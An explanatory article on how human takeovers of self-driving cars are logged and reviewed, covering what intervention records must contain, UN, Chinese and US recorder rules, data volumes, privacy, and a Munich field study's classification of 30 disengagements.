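# Logging human interventions in self-driving cars and reviewing them afterwards

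## Why a human takeover leaves the system's own performance unknown

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software steers, brakes and accelerates for at least part of a trip. The term covers two kinds of product. An automated driving system is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on. Waymo, a robotaxi company, builds one. A driver-assistance system also steers and controls speed, but the person in the driver's seat must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. Tesla sells one under the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised). An intervention is any human act that changes what either kind of system is doing, whether to overrule the software or to help it, and it can be made from inside the car or remotely. Engineers and regulators have long tried to learn from interventions how well the software drives by itself.

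A car under software control approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The person in the driver's seat thinks the car is going too fast and presses the brake, which ends automated mode. The car slows, and the pedestrian stays where he is. The software may have been about to brake half a second later, or it may have failed to detect the pedestrian. Or the pedestrian may have been waiting for a bus, in which case no braking was necessary. The data from before the brake press can make one of these possibilities more likely than the others, but nobody observed how the software would have driven the next few seconds.

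*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes the same difficulty from inside a test programme. Cautious takeovers make testing safer, so an event with a person at the wheel may end differently than it would have without one. This difference matters most when a company is deciding whether to remove the person from the car.

### Who intervenes

Companies that test an automated driving system on public roads employ trained test drivers to supervise it and take over when needed. A takeover is an intervention in which a person in the vehicle assumes control. In 2019, Waymo's test drivers supervised 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, watching the road and the system but not navigating, planning a path or steering. Brad Templeton, in *Google releases detailed intervention rates* (2016), wrote that companies tell test drivers to take the wheel if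 anything dangerous is happening on the road, even when the car has done nothing wrong. Templeton, a commentator who had earlier worked on Google's car, thinks this policy is right because the public should not serve as test subjects. However, it prevents companies from observing how the system itself would have responded in the situations where they would most like to know.

Owners of cars with driver assistance do a job similar to a test driver's, but without the training. The system has no duty to warn them. Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, explains in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the supervisor is supposed to notice a problem and intervene, and often gets the blame for a crash even if the automation was steering. Koopman adds that an onlooker can hardly tell a test car with a test driver from a consumer car with a supervising owner. The two differ mainly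 in what the manufacturer says it is building.

Remote assistance is advice or instructions that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. They answer requests that the cars send, and the software can use or reject each answer. Although the agent does not take over, nobody knows what the car would have done without help. It might have waited safely, blocked the street or made a poor choice.

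Remote workers can sometimes do more than advise the car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that a Waymo team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. According to the news site techyes, Tesla acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drive cars at up to 10 mph. This is remote driving, which *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) defines as direct control of a vehicle from a remote location, and it is a much stronger intervention than advice.

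### Who ends automated mode, and for what reason

The most common term in company and government statistics is disengagement, which means the end of automated mode, whether the person or the system ended it. Definitions vary. Schwall and colleagues count every exit from automated mode and note that California's rules, which require companies to report disengagements, used the word only for certain safety-relevant exits. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of a research vehicle near Munich, counts only unplanned events in which a safety driver or remote operator takes manual control to change the car's motion. Switching the system off at the end of a shift is therefore a disengagement for Schwall and colleagues but not in the Munich study.

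Self-driving software tests itself constantly, and during road testing it may hand control to the driver as a precaution when a self-test fails. Google's figures for its first reporting period in California, relayed in Templeton's 2016 article, show how much these system-initiated disengagements can differ from driver-initiated ones. Over about 420,000 miles, the software gave up control 272 times after detecting an anomaly. Google counted another 69 disengagements as safety-related and judged that 13 of them would probably have ended in a contact if the driver had done nothing, including two with traffic cones.

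When the system initiates a disengagement, we don't know what the car would have done with nobody there to take control. Templeton presumed that a less capable backup would take over, and wrote in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that a driverless car would typically come to a quick stop, which may be harmless on a side street but less so on a fast road. Some system-initiated disengagements have little to do with the road. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta and found that the systems also switched themselves off when they detected that the driver was inattentive or speeding.

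Human-initiated disengagements have a wider range of causes. Test drivers take breaks, swap seats, return to base, or turn onto a road that the company is not testing. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its drivers sometimes disengaged as a courtesy to other motorists. Nordhoff's Tesla users took over because they expected a failure, a passenger was uncomfortable, the car was taking the wrong route, they like driving, or, in a few cases, they were embarrassed by what the car was doing in front of others. Expected failure was among the most common themes, with 138 mentions, compared with 17 for the pleasure of manual driving. These figures come from a search for pairs of keywords in the transcripts of people recruited through online forums, so they reflect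 what users talk about and are a poor guide to how often each kind of takeover happens.

Takeovers for breaks and route changes are fairly easy to exclude. Those made for safety are harder to interpret, because a driver's sincere worry can be mistaken. In the Munich study, 30 disengagements occurred over 236 km, and an expert who later reviewed the recorded data concluded that the system had been driving safely and legally in six of them. In five of those six, the car was approaching an object it had detected, but the driver could not see that it had. The expert still had to judge what would have happened without the takeover, and did so from the data alone, without the driver's account.

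### One event, two possible outcomes

When a person intervenes, sensors can record what happened with the person's help but not the unaided outcome, which is what would have happened had nobody intervened. No sensor can record that outcome because it never occurred.

A little notation shows what this does to a safety figure. Give each traffic situation *i* a value *U*ᵢ, equal to 1 if the system on its own would have had a contact and 0 if it would not. The number of contacts the system would have had alone is then

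unaided contacts = (sum of *U*ᵢ where nobody intervened) + (sum of *U*ᵢ where somebody did).

The first sum can be calculated from the logs because the system drove alone in those situations, but the second is missing because it depends on what the system would have done if nobody had intervened. People intervene when they think something is about to go wrong, so the missing cases probably include many of the situations the system would have handled worst. The second sum therefore can't be extrapolated from the rest of the driving, as it could be if interventions happened at random.

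Human help can also make things worse. ArenaEV describes a Tesla robotaxi in Houston that got stuck on a dead-end street and hit a tree stump during a remote rescue. A crash log would show a contact there, but the car might not have hit anything if it had been left where it was. Takeovers don't always add caution, either. Schwall and colleagues imagine a car that slows for a pedestrian who has no intention of crossing. The test driver sees this, takes over and resumes speed, so the car goes faster than it would have on its own.

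"Bad outcome" also needs a definition. It can cover only collisions, or it can also include near misses (events without contact in which the margin of time or distance fell below a stated limit) or breaches of traffic law. A takeover counts as needed if reviewers judge that it prevented a bad outcome under the chosen definition. Three of the Munich takeovers came after the software misread a red light as green or as switched off. The study classed these as violations without immediate physical danger, so they were needed if breaches of traffic law count as bad outcomes, but not if only collisions do.

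### What crash counts and takeover counts measure

| | The system alone would have done badly | The system alone would have coped |
|---|---|---|
| **Person takes over** | Needed takeover, usually with no crash to show for it | Unneeded takeover |
| **Person does not take over** | Crash, near miss or violation | Ordinary driving |

A crash count includes crashes where the driver didn't take over and crashes where the takeover came too late or went wrong. It doesn't include crashes that a takeover prevented, so a low count reflects the combined performance of the car and its driver. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) than in manually driven Teslas. It also reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes had a driver-monitoring warning in the preceding seven seconds, as evidence that drivers were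 paying attention. If they were, they may have prevented some collisions, but the reported reduction doesn't show how many.

A takeover count has the opposite fault, since it adds the two upper cells together. Waymo's data give an idea of the scale. In the 2020 study the company used counterfactual simulation, which re-runs a recorded situation in software with the takeover removed, and found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. The remainder came to 29 simulated contacts, meaning contacts that occurred in the simulation and not on the road. It follows that there were at least 29,000 disengagements, and anyone who read each as a narrowly avoided crash would have been wrong a thousand times over. Yet the crash record alone would have misled in the other direction. It held 18 actual contacts, one of them from a small amount of driverless operation, against a total of 47 once the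 simulated ones are included. (Most of the 47 involved an error by another road user, so the total is no tally of software mistakes either.)

The number of takeovers depends on the supervisor as well as the system. Koopman gives the example of a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row. By then its owner has stopped watching for stop signs and will probably not brake in time when the car runs the thousandth. Before that failure, the number of takeovers at stop signs is zero, as it would be for a car that never fails. Good automation makes people worse at supervising it, so takeovers may become less frequent because the software has improved, the supervisor has become less attentive, or both.

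The same doubt arises when the supervised driver is a person. Hans and Adamy followed 25 trainee remote drivers over 14,292 km in Las Vegas, each with a safety driver in the car, and found that interventions per 100 km fell steeply during a trainee's first 400 km. The decline suggests that the trainees learned, but safety drivers would also have intervened less if they had come to trust a trainee, and a count of interventions cannot separate the two effects.

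Reporting choices also affect the numbers. According to Templeton's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Apple reported every type of disengagement for half a year, including ordinary software warnings, and its figures improved greatly when it switched to reporting only significant ones.

### The proposal

It may be possible to estimate the missing sum in the equation even if it cannot be observed. The proposal is to (i) log every intervention with enough data to reconstruct the situation; (ii) review each one, by expert judgement, simulation or both, to decide whether the system would have coped unaided; and (iii) use those decisions, together with the crashes that did occur, to estimate how the system would perform without human help.

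The idea has no single author, and Google was already doing something close to it by 2015. The closest thing to a public statement of it is Templeton's *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* (2017), which suggests that every team should have to report the incidents that would have caused accidents. He added that this takes a good simulator, which the law can hardly require everyone to have. His 2022 article sorts disengagements by what simulation shows would have happened, from a severe contact to nothing more than a driver's misplaced worry, but doubts that companies would all measure the same way without audits. *Tesla Autopilot's negligence and regulation* contains a looser version for consumer cars. It mentions the number of human interventions that prevent accidents caused by Autopilot as a statistic that auditors could use but are less likely to get.

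Interventions are easiest to log and review in test fleets, since the company owns the cars, trains the drivers and keeps the data. Templeton wrote in 2022 that there was no way to tell which interventions by Tesla's customers were needed and which were merely cautious. For remote assistance, the public doesn't even know how many interventions there are. US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies in February 2026, and Senator Markey's office (2026) found that their safety practices varied widely. techyes reports that he also complained of a refusal to disclose the number of remote interventions.

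## What a record of an intervention has to contain

To judge an intervention rather than just count it, a reviewer needs to know what happened, what the software had detected and was about to do, and what the person was reacting to. Many countries require cars with automated driving systems to store some of this data, but the rest exists only if the company chose to keep it.

### What each item of data is for

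A record needs time stamps finer than one second to put events in order. A car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in one second. If the software starts to brake and the driver presses the pedal within the same second, a clock that counts whole seconds can't show which came first. The cameras, pedals and driving software also need a common clock, or a reviewer may match the wrong image to the brake press.

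The record also has to identify who or what ended automated mode, and how. The driver may have used the brake, steering wheel, accelerator or a button, or the system may have detected its own fault. Reviewers also need to know whether the system had asked the driver to take over, because otherwise a driver who obeyed a request looks the same as one who overruled the software. These requests can start well before the event. In May 2026, the UK transport department gave a UN working group a paper on a US crash investigation. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks the drafting of vehicle rules, the driver received a five-second alert, an eight-second alert, and then a third with an instruction to put hands on the wheel. A recorder that kept only the last seven seconds before the collision would have missed the first alert completely. For remote assistance, the record has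 to include the car's request, the agent's answer, and whether the software followed it.

Steering and pedal inputs show how the driver intervened. A light touch on the brake suggests caution, a full emergency stop suggests alarm, and a press on the accelerator suggests that the driver thought the car was driving too cautiously. Speed and position let the reviewer work out how much room the car had left and which speed limit and priority rules applied.

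Raw sensor data let the reviewer see the street independently of the software's interpretation. They include camera images and measurements from radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The record should also cover the seconds after the takeover, because whether a pedestrian then steps into the road or boards a bus affects the verdict on the intervention. This evidence is still imperfect, since a pedestrian who stayed on the kerb may have done so because he saw the car slow down.

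The list of detected objects records the software's estimates of what each object was, where it was, how fast it was moving and where it would go next. By comparing this list with the images, a reviewer can tell whether the software missed an object or detected it but misjudged it. Finding out why it missed an object takes more data. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway, and the Tesla's driver died. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a staff member at the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, as saying that the data established that the car had not detected the truck but were "not sufficient to let us know why".

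The planned path is the route and speed the software had computed for the next few seconds. It is the most direct evidence of what the car would have done without the takeover, but it goes out of date quickly because the software replans many times a second. Even if the last plan before the takeover was to keep going at 40 km/h, the next one might have been to brake.

The record has to include the software version the car was running, so that a reviewer can tell whether cars on the road today still have the fault. To re-run the situation, an engineer also needs to load that version or know exactly how its replacement differs.

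Driver gaze, which a camera inside the car can track, shows whether the driver had been watching the hazard for some time or looked up late and braked in fright. Steering wheel data are a poor substitute, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. In the 2016 crash, investigators could establish that the driver had his hands off the wheel for 37 of the 37.5 minutes he spent on Autopilot and touched it eight times after warnings.

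A record needs the driver's stated reason for taking over, because no sensor can supply it. The expert in the Munich study had to work without it, and some of Nordhoff's Tesla users took over for reasons that no recorder would show. Recording a voice note straight after the takeover takes little effort, but the note is still a self-report, and a driver who braked for no good reason may be inclined to remember a better one.

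### One takeover in three recorders

Recorders differ greatly in how many of these items they keep. In the earlier example of the pedestrian at the kerb, the person in the driver's seat might press the brake at 14:03:07, when the car is travelling at 40 km/h and is 30 metres from the pedestrian. As before, the pedestrian stays where he is.

*Crash Tracker* describes a voluntary specification for event logs published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. It covers vehicles that can drive themselves but may need a person to take over, and more capable ones. The log has an entry each time someone switches the system on or off or overrides it by braking or steering, and also for emergency manoeuvres, major malfunctions and collisions. Each entry contains at least the event, its cause, and the date and time to the second. For example, a reviewer might learn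 that a human ended automated mode at 14:03:07 by braking. That is enough to count the takeover and to separate it from a system fault, but not to decide whether the takeover was needed, because the entry would be the same if a child had run into the road or if the driver had wanted to stop for coffee.

A crash-triggered recorder, usually called an event data recorder, constantly overwrites its memory and saves the last few seconds only when it senses a crash. Here it would have saved nothing, and it might have saved nothing even if the car had hit the pedestrian. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that these recorders typically respond to crashes severe enough to set off the airbags, which a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not be. If the recorder had triggered, the reviewer could have seen the car's speed and when the driver braked, but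 nothing about the pedestrian.

A full sensor log contains the images, the detected objects, the planned path and the driver's inputs. Say it shows that the software had detected the pedestrian two seconds earlier and planned to start braking half a second after the driver did. The reviewer can check whether that would have been soon enough. The deceleration a car needs to stop from speed *v* within distance *d* is

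*a* = *v*² / 2*d*.

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and 30 metres away, the car needs to brake at about 2.1 m/s² to stop in time. After another half second it has 24.4 metres left and needs about 2.5 m/s², which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The takeover looks unneeded if the software would have carried out its plan. If the pedestrian is visible in the camera image but missing from the list of detected objects, the software had a serious fault, but the car would probably still have passed him safely because he never left the kerb. Whether that takeover counts as needed depends on the standard used. With a full log, an engineer can also re-run the drive in simulation without the brake press.

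### What the UN rules require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes most of the world's shared vehicle rules. Its Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while the driver does something else. According to the United Nations (2020) treaty record, the regulation dates from 24 June 2020, entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties. Under the text published by MarkLines, an automotive data service, the driver can override the system at any time.

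Each car under Regulation 157 must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which is essentially an event log. The log gains an entry when the automated driving system starts or stops, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Ordinary gentle braking by the software produces no entry. If automated mode ends, the entry gives the reason, such as a button press or an override through the steering wheel, brake or accelerator. The date and time are accurate to within a second, and the software version must be identifiable. The log must preserve the order of entries that share a time stamp. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

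Under Regulation 157, the car therefore records a takeover even if there is no crash, but a reviewer could conclude no more from that record than from the entry at 14:03:07.

Regulation 185, on automated driving systems in general, goes further. The UN forum adopted it in June 2026 together with a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Regulation 157 took effect seven months after its adoption, and at that pace Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027.

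The new rules combine two kinds of recorder. For the data-storage part, UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* (April 2026) recommends time-stamped entries when the system is switched on or off, when it leaves the conditions its maker designed it for, and when it makes a fallback response because it can't continue normally. It also recommends time series (repeated measurements) of the car's motion and sensor information, including camera images, around triggering events such as collisions. An April 2026 correction to the draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), makes the images mandatory for the seven seconds before and after a triggering event. In February, the working group on recorders approved a definition of detected objects, after a proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK.

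A reviewer could learn a good deal about our pedestrian from images and detected objects, but the recorder probably wouldn't save them. The driver's brake press would produce a time-stamped entry, but the guidance's example triggers don't include a takeover that ends without contact. The working group left near misses to a second phase. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's March 2026 notes, members still had to clarify what a near miss is and what recording one would add to safety. They scheduled the second phase for a meeting in Berlin on 6–8 October 2026. The group on automated driving has also asked for authority to draft amendments to both new texts.

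### China and the United States

China's rule is the national standard GB 44497-2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024). It took effect on 1 January 2026 for new models applying for approval, and it allows two types of recorder. All buses and heavier goods vehicles must have a Type II recorder, which stores a fixed list of data the whole time the automated driving system is on. Passenger cars and light vans can have the simpler Type I, which stores brief timestamp events, impacts, and "events with collision risk".

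This last category is the closest any of these rules comes to keeping detailed data on a near miss. The automated driving system triggers it by requesting braking harder than 5 m/s², about twice what the car in the example needed. This works well when the software recognises a danger late and brakes hard, but badly for takeovers, because a driver who brakes first may remove the need for the request. Software that has failed to detect a pedestrian won't request any braking for him at all. A Type I recorder could therefore keep only a timestamp entry for the takeovers that a reviewer would most like to see in detail. A Type II recorder would keep data from before and after the brake press for as long as automated mode stayed on, but only the listed items.

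GB 44497-2024 applies to automated driving systems. A separate standard for driver assistance, with its own data-recording requirements, will apply from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) reports that a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems will apply from 1 July 2027.

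The US event data recorder rule (49 CFR Part 563) sets standards for crash recorders in light vehicles. It doesn't require carmakers to fit one, but nearly all new cars have one. The recorder must save an event if the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or if an airbag deploys. The required data include speed, accelerator position, whether the brake was on, seat-belt use and airbag timing, but not whether automation was driving. A December 2024 amendment extended the pre-crash record from five seconds to 20 and raised the sampling rate from two to ten samples a second, with a first compliance date of September 2027. At 40 km/h, a car travels 1.1 metres between samples at the new rate, compared with 5.6 metres at the old one. The UN working group chose the same rate for its own crash recorders in March 2026, despite carmakers' objections about the burden.

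The new UN texts don't change US requirements by themselves. *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country first takes a global technical regulation through its own national process and can decline to adopt it.

| Rule | Trigger | Main data | Retention | Status in late 2026 | Takeover without a crash |
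|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Start or end of automated mode, takeover request, emergency manoeuvre, collision, failure | Flag, reason, date, time, software version | New entries replace the oldest | In force since 2021 | Yes, as a log entry |
| UN Regulation 185 | Similar events for log entries; collisions and other triggering events for time series | Log entries; vehicle motion, detected objects and images for triggering events | Apparently several months for time series, judging from carmakers' comments | Adopted June 2026 | Log entry; probably no images or time series |
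| China, GB 44497-2024 | Type I: timestamp events, impacts, requested braking above 5 m/s². Type II: continuous | Set list of data elements in two grades | Depends on memory capacity; nothing may overwrite locked data | In force for new models | Type I: probably a timestamp only. Type II: yes |
| US, Part 563 | Sudden change of speed, or airbag deployment | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbags | Permanent after an airbag deployment; otherwise later events may replace it | In force; longer record due from 2027 | No |

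### Why companies keep windows

If full logs are so much more useful, companies could simply keep everything. The obstacle is volume. Euro NCAP's *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance*, from the European body that rates new cars for safety, specifies a modest set of sensors for recording a drive. There are four cameras, normally with 720p resolution, at 20 to 30 frames a second, and a lidar with 128 beams that rotates ten times a second. An uncompressed 720p image has 1,280 × 720 pixels at three bytes each, or 2.76 megabytes. At the higher frame rate the cameras produce

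4 × 30 × 2.76 MB ≈ 332 MB per second.

The lidar adds about 21 MB per second, assuming that each beam takes 1,024 measurements per rotation and each measurement needs 16 bytes. Neither figure is in the specification. The total is about 353 MB per second, or 1.27 terabytes per hour. A fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's, would produce about 38,000 terabytes a day if each car drove ten hours with this equipment. Robotaxis generally carry more sensors than this, so the actual amount of raw data would be higher.

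Compressing the video to 5 megabits per second per camera, an ordinary rate for video of this size, would reduce the storage needed for all four cameras to 9 gigabytes an hour. A human reviewer would hardly notice the difference. But compression removes fine detail, so the driving software, when re-run on the compressed images, could miss a distant pedestrian it had detected on the road.

Cars usually keep only a window of data around each event. The car writes its data into a temporary memory that holds the most recent seconds or minutes, overwriting the oldest data as it goes. When a trigger occurs, the car copies the memory's contents to permanent storage and keeps recording for a set time. With the UN's limits of seven seconds before and seven after, one event takes up about 4.9 gigabytes uncompressed. With Euro NCAP's sensors and an assumed average of 30 km/h, the Munich car would have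 recorded about 10 terabytes over its 236 km. Windows around its 30 disengagements would have needed 148 gigabytes, or 1.5% of that. Windows also reduce the amount of data to upload, which is slow and expensive over a mobile network.

The choice of trigger determines which events a reviewer can see. A test fleet can make every takeover a trigger, since its cars have plenty of storage and return to a depot. Carmakers have resisted broad triggers for the cars and lorries they sell. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed triggering recording by time to collision, which is the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a position paper on the idea that carmakers and suppliers had submitted by then. For heavy vehicles, OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles*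 (2026), from the international associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, rejects sudden deceleration as too sensitive a trigger for data that must be kept for several months. Their concern about storage is reasonable, because drivers brake sharply for many harmless reasons and each false alarm uses up memory. But their preferred triggers, a detected collision or the deployment of safety restraints such as airbags, would exclude every successful takeover.

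Logs that cover only the time around a takeover leave out the moments when the driver should have intervened and didn't. A company can reduce this problem by adding recording triggers that don't depend on the driver, such as a short time to collision, and by keeping a random sample of uneventful driving for comparison.

### Who can read the data, and who can change them

In the 2016 Tesla investigation, a Tesla engineer joined the federal team to extract and interpret the car's data. This worked because Tesla cooperated, but it left investigators dependent on the company whose product they were investigating. The new UN rules are meant to reduce this dependence. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, stored data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are in the car or elsewhere. In the UK, carmakers that want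 a lane-keeping system listed as self-driving must explain how to download the data and how long the car keeps them, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Even once downloaded, a list of detected objects in a company's private format may be of little use to anyone else, because they may not be able to interpret it.

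Regulation 157 requires protection against manipulation, including erasure, and the electrical engineers' specification includes a tamper-resistant electronic lock. These measures help stop an owner from deleting an awkward entry after a crash. They protect less against the manufacturer, which writes the software that creates the record and usually holds the only copy of full logs. A company could partly address this by sending an outside body, soon after each event, a cryptographic hash of the log, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The outside body could then detect later editing without seeing the images. It could not tell whether the company had failed to make a log or count an intervention unless it also had an independent list of every time automated mode ended.

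More complete records are also more intrusive. A position log reveals where the driver lives and works, a cabin camera records the driver's face, and the outside cameras film people who have never agreed to it. The EU's crash recorder rules, as published on EUR-Lex, exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. This protects drivers' privacy well, but a reviewer couldn't match such a record to a particular takeover. Under UNECE's interpretation document, the car's display must show when automated mode started and ended, but data protection rules restrict access to the time stamps. In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the contents of a crash recorder the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee, but it was not designed for robotaxis, whose owner is often the company under scrutiny.

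People still disagree about how much the public should see. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes a proposal by an international group of researchers, insurers and officials that would make companies publish their black-box data, so that independent analysts could study failures and other manufacturers could learn from them. The group expected insurers, courts and customers to push for this, rather than a government mandate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supported adopting the global technical regulation but warned NHTSA that it could put personal privacy and confidential business information at risk. The concern about business information is understandable, since a competitor could learn a good deal about a company's software from thousands of its planned paths.

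A company could release only the list of objects the software detected, without images. An entry for a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead identifies nobody. However, a reviewer with only this list can't discover a pedestrian the software missed. To find such omissions, someone outside the company would need access to the images, under whatever confidentiality rules the law imposes.

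## How experts review a takeover and decide whether it was needed

With a full log, a reviewer can usually tell what the car and the driver did. Whether the takeover was needed still depends on which outcomes count as bad, and reviewers can choose among several standards for deciding that.

### What counts as coping

Under the narrowest standard, contact, a takeover was needed only if the car would otherwise have hit something. People rarely argue about what a collision is, and Waymo's count of simulated contacts uses this standard. Koopman shows its weakness with a hypothetical company that reports a disengagement only if later analysis finds that the car would have hit something. A test driver at this company takes over because the car is about to pass a pedestrian and the gap looks small. The company can reasonably leave the event out if the car would have missed the pedestrian by 10 to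 20 feet, but its rule also leaves out a miss of one inch. A car that passes people at a distance of one inch will eventually hit one, and no reconstruction of the event is accurate enough to tell a one-inch miss from a collision.

A standard that forbids near misses would catch a pass with one inch to spare, if somebody sets how close counts as a near miss. *The Alabama VIP older driver study rationale and design* defines a near-crash as any situation that requires a rapid evasive manoeuvre close to the limits of what the vehicle can do. This definition works for ordinary driving, where analysts can look for a swerve or a hard stop, but less well for takeovers, because a good test driver brakes early and gently and the data show neither. The reviewer has to judge whether an evasive manoeuvre would have become necessary a second or two later if the driver had not taken over.

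A reviewer can also count traffic violations, such as running a red light at an empty junction, and stranded vehicles, which endanger nobody at first but may block an ambulance. Reed, Balcombe and colleagues (2021), in *A review of CAV safety benchmarking*, a report for the British Standards Institution, point out that a car that fails to detect a red light won't log a violation. Stops are easy to detect, but a reviewer needs the context to tell whether the car had a good reason to stop.

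The most demanding standard is to drive as well as a careful human. Reed and colleagues consider *Roadcraft*, the British police drivers' handbook, one of the best descriptions of such driving. A careful driver slows down near a cyclist or pedestrian even when that person could not get into the car's path, which a purely mathematical rule for avoiding collisions would not require. But an engineer can't do much with advice to handle hazards "safely and smoothly". The experts Reed and colleagues interviewed also warned against using human driving as the benchmark, since people speed and pass cyclists too closely.

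Engineers who test automatic emergency braking face the reverse problem of deciding whether the car was right to overrule the driver. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, found three definitions of a "required" intervention in the literature: one that the user would expect, one justified by a measure of risk, and one without which a collision would have happened. They conclude that none of the three is enough to decide the question, so the classification still depends mostly on the person who labels the event. In a takeover, the test driver applies something like the first definition, so a reviewer who later applies the third will often judge the takeover unnecessary even though the driver acted properly.

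### The Munich field study

Seegert and colleagues tried to keep these standards separate. Over four days in September 2025, they ran a converted Volkswagen van on a fixed suburban route of up to 9.9 km, with city streets, rural roads and a stretch of highway. The van used an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. It covered 236 km in 26 rides, with a safety driver at the wheel, an operator who monitored the software, and a remote operator who could guide the van or take over. There were 30 disengagements, an average of one every 7.9 km, and six rides had none. The remote operator initiated five of the 30, each time to free the stuck van.

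The van recorded sensor data, its own motion, and the main inputs and outputs of each software module. Afterwards, an expert annotator reviewed the scene leading up to each disengagement, traced the chain of causes, named one primary cause, and assigned one of five levels of criticality.

| Level | Meaning | Number | Standard under which the takeover was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the takeover | 13, together with the next level | No contact |
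| Precautionary | The software misbehaved for a time but would likely have recovered | See above | No near miss or careful driving, depending on the case |
| Regulatory violation | The van would have broken a traffic rule, without immediate danger | 3 | No traffic violation |
| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely but could not continue | 8 | No stranded vehicle |
| False positive | The van was driving safely and legally | 6 | None |

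A chart in the study separates the first two levels by colour, but the text gives no total for either. Under the contact standard, at most 13 takeovers were needed, or one every 18 km or more. Also counting violations, deadlocks and all the precautionary cases raises the number to 24, or one every 10 km, with the same recordings and annotator.

Perception failures caused 12 of the disengagements (40%). In eight of these the software lost track of an object it had already detected, and in four it misread a traffic light. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. Planning failures caused another eight disengagements (26.7%), six of them because vehicles were parked in the van's lane and the software couldn't tell a parked car from one waiting in a queue. Hardware failures caused three and a positioning error caused one. The annotator attributed the remaining six (20%)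 to over-cautious humans.

In one of the planning cases, the van was turning left across oncoming traffic while a bus hid an approaching car. The perception software could not have detected the car sooner, and by the time it came into view, the van could no longer brake enough. A reviewer who only looked for detection errors would have found none. The planning software had no way to allow for a car hidden behind the bus, as a careful human driver would have.

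Five of the over-cautious takeovers happened near detected objects, and a sixth happened at the stop line of a traffic light. Seegert and colleagues attribute all six to a lack of trust and recommend showing the driver how confident the system is. Although the software was working correctly in these cases, the label "false positive" is a little unfair to the driver. The van lost track of objects eight times in 236 km, which gave a driver some reason to brake for the next one.

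The "precautionary" level is the hardest to assign because the annotator must predict what the software would have done without the takeover. The definition says that the software "would likely have recovered", but sets no probability, time limit or minimum gap. In one recorded failure, the software lost track of a bus directly ahead and began to accelerate towards it. If the software had detected the bus again one second after the driver braked, an annotator could argue that it would then have braked by itself. But the driver had already slowed the van, so its sensors were viewing the bus from further back than they would have been without the takeover. The recording can show that the software recovered after the takeover, but it is weaker evidence that the software would have recovered in time without one.

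Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that their levels are subjective, and suggest adding numerical measures and short debriefs with the drivers. Because only one person labelled the events, we can't tell how often a second annotator would have disagreed, and a lenient annotator may push every borderline case in the same direction. The sample is also so small that moving one event to another level changes that level's share by 3.3 percentage points. Even if every label is right, 6 over-cautious takeovers out of 30 is compatible with a long-run share of about 10% to 37% (a 95% interval that treats the events as independent). The 20% figure is therefore a poor guide to any other fleet.

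### Measuring how close the car came

Reviewers can replace part of this judgement with arithmetic. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews dozens of measures of how dangerous a traffic situation is, and three of them are useful here. For a car at distance *d* behind something in its path, closing the gap at speed Δ*v*:

time to collision = *d* / Δ*v*

required deceleration = Δ*v*² / 2*d*

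The second formula extends the one used earlier for a stationary pedestrian, and it assumes that the road user ahead holds a constant speed. The third measure, post-encroachment time, applies when two paths cross:

post-encroachment time = time when the second road user enters the shared area − time when the first leaves it.

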